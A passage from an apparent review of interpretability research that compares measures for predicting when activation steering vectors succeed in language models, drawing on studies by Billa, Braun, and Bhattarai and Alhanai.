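For "Paris is the capital of", the concept is accessible at a layer if the model would already answer "France" there.

Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-token answers, a consistent template and about 22 items per answer. The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with the target answer and the rest, and the steering effect was the rise in the target token's probability. Across 24 of the families, the highest accessibility at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering towards a continent raised its probability by 0.77.

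These correlations are partly due to families with accessibility near zero, which almost never respond to steering. Without those families, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. In an earlier comparison, where the families also differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Billa argues that those differences hid the real relationship. That may be right, but a developer choosing among real concepts will face such differences too.

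Accessibility also did not predict some failures. A family about gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the target, "she", already having a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. But 0.4 is near the probability at which a token responds most to steering under Shafran and Geva's formula, so something else probably limited the effect.

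In Billa's test, a trained probe was over 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering in early layers had no effect. In four transformers, accessibility stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80 per cent of the layers and then rose sharply. If the five domain names in the Big Five experiment follow this pattern in Llama 3, the edit to layer 16 of 32 was too early, however accurate the probe was there. Applying the logit lens to the original 60 prompts would test this, though not conclusively, since Billa could steer refusals from the middle layer of a smaller Llama model.

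### Agreement and separation

Two other studies examine the examples used to compute a steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. On average, steering raised the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer, but it lowered it for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across the datasets.

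Braun found that datasets with higher values on either of two measures had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Each pair of examples in a dataset gives a difference between two activation vectors, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first measure, directional agreement, is the mean cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The second is how far apart the two groups of examples lie along the steering vector, which Braun calculates in essentially the same way as Cohen's $d$ for a single neuron.

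Braun trained steering vectors with seven kinds of prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86), but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and mostly the same datasets remained hard to steer. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in the behaviours or the questions than in the wording of the training prompts.

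Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector $\mu$ divided by the total variance within the two groups:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

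If the two averages are 4 units apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 1. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Steerability here is how much the desired answer's logit increases, relative to the other answer's, per unit of steering strength.

To understand why, they made artificial activations from a known direction plus interference from other directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the calculated steering vector matched the known direction. Good separation may therefore mean that the examples were clean enough to find the right direction. The artificial data had no output to steer, so this result doesn't show whether a more accurate vector steers text better.

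Some of the correlation may also come from unequal steering strengths. In Braun's data, the more steerable datasets had longer activation differences, and a longer average difference changes the activations more. Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio also rises with the length of the vector. Repeating the tests at strengths that disturb neutral text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker did, would show how much of the correlation remains.

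### Why some measures predict and others don't

These correlations seem to conflict with the finding that a static cosine is a poor guide to steering. Ong and colleagues even tested a common safety check, the cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction, and found no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals. But a cosine can be informative, since Braun's directional agreement is an average of cosines. The studies compare different things:

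| Measure | What it compares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linear accessibility | Internal states with the correct output token | Probability of one token |
| Agreement and separation | Examples of one behaviour with each other | Logits of two answers |
| Output score | Output with and without the edit | Concept in generated text |
| Cosine between directions | Two behaviours with each other | Side effects in generated text |

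How well success can be predicted probably depends as much on the outcome being predicted as on the measure used to predict it. It is easier to predict whether a vector will raise the token it was designed to raise than how it will affect some other behaviour in a long answer. The concepts matter too, as the drop to 0.18 in Billa's mixed families shows.

Galeone and colleagues' experiment still conflicts with Braun's measure, which would presumably have predicted success. Invented and real entities were almost perfectly separable along the mean difference, yet adding it made refusals rarer. The conflict probably arises because the examples differ in kind. Braun's standard examples end with one of the two answers, and the test then measures the logits of those answers, so the steering vector is tied to the output. Galeone and colleagues' examples differed in the question, and none showed the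 model refusing. Separation can show that a direction is well defined, but whether adding it produces the desired output depends on what the examples contrast.

This also fits the two Big Five experiments, because Deng and colleagues contrasted answers while Harada and Hamada contrasted statements to classify. No one has tested accessibility, agreement or separation on sets of neurons, or on judged open answers like those in Deng and colleagues' experiment. For open text, the best-supported predictors are still the output score and the change in confidence, both of which require running the edit once.
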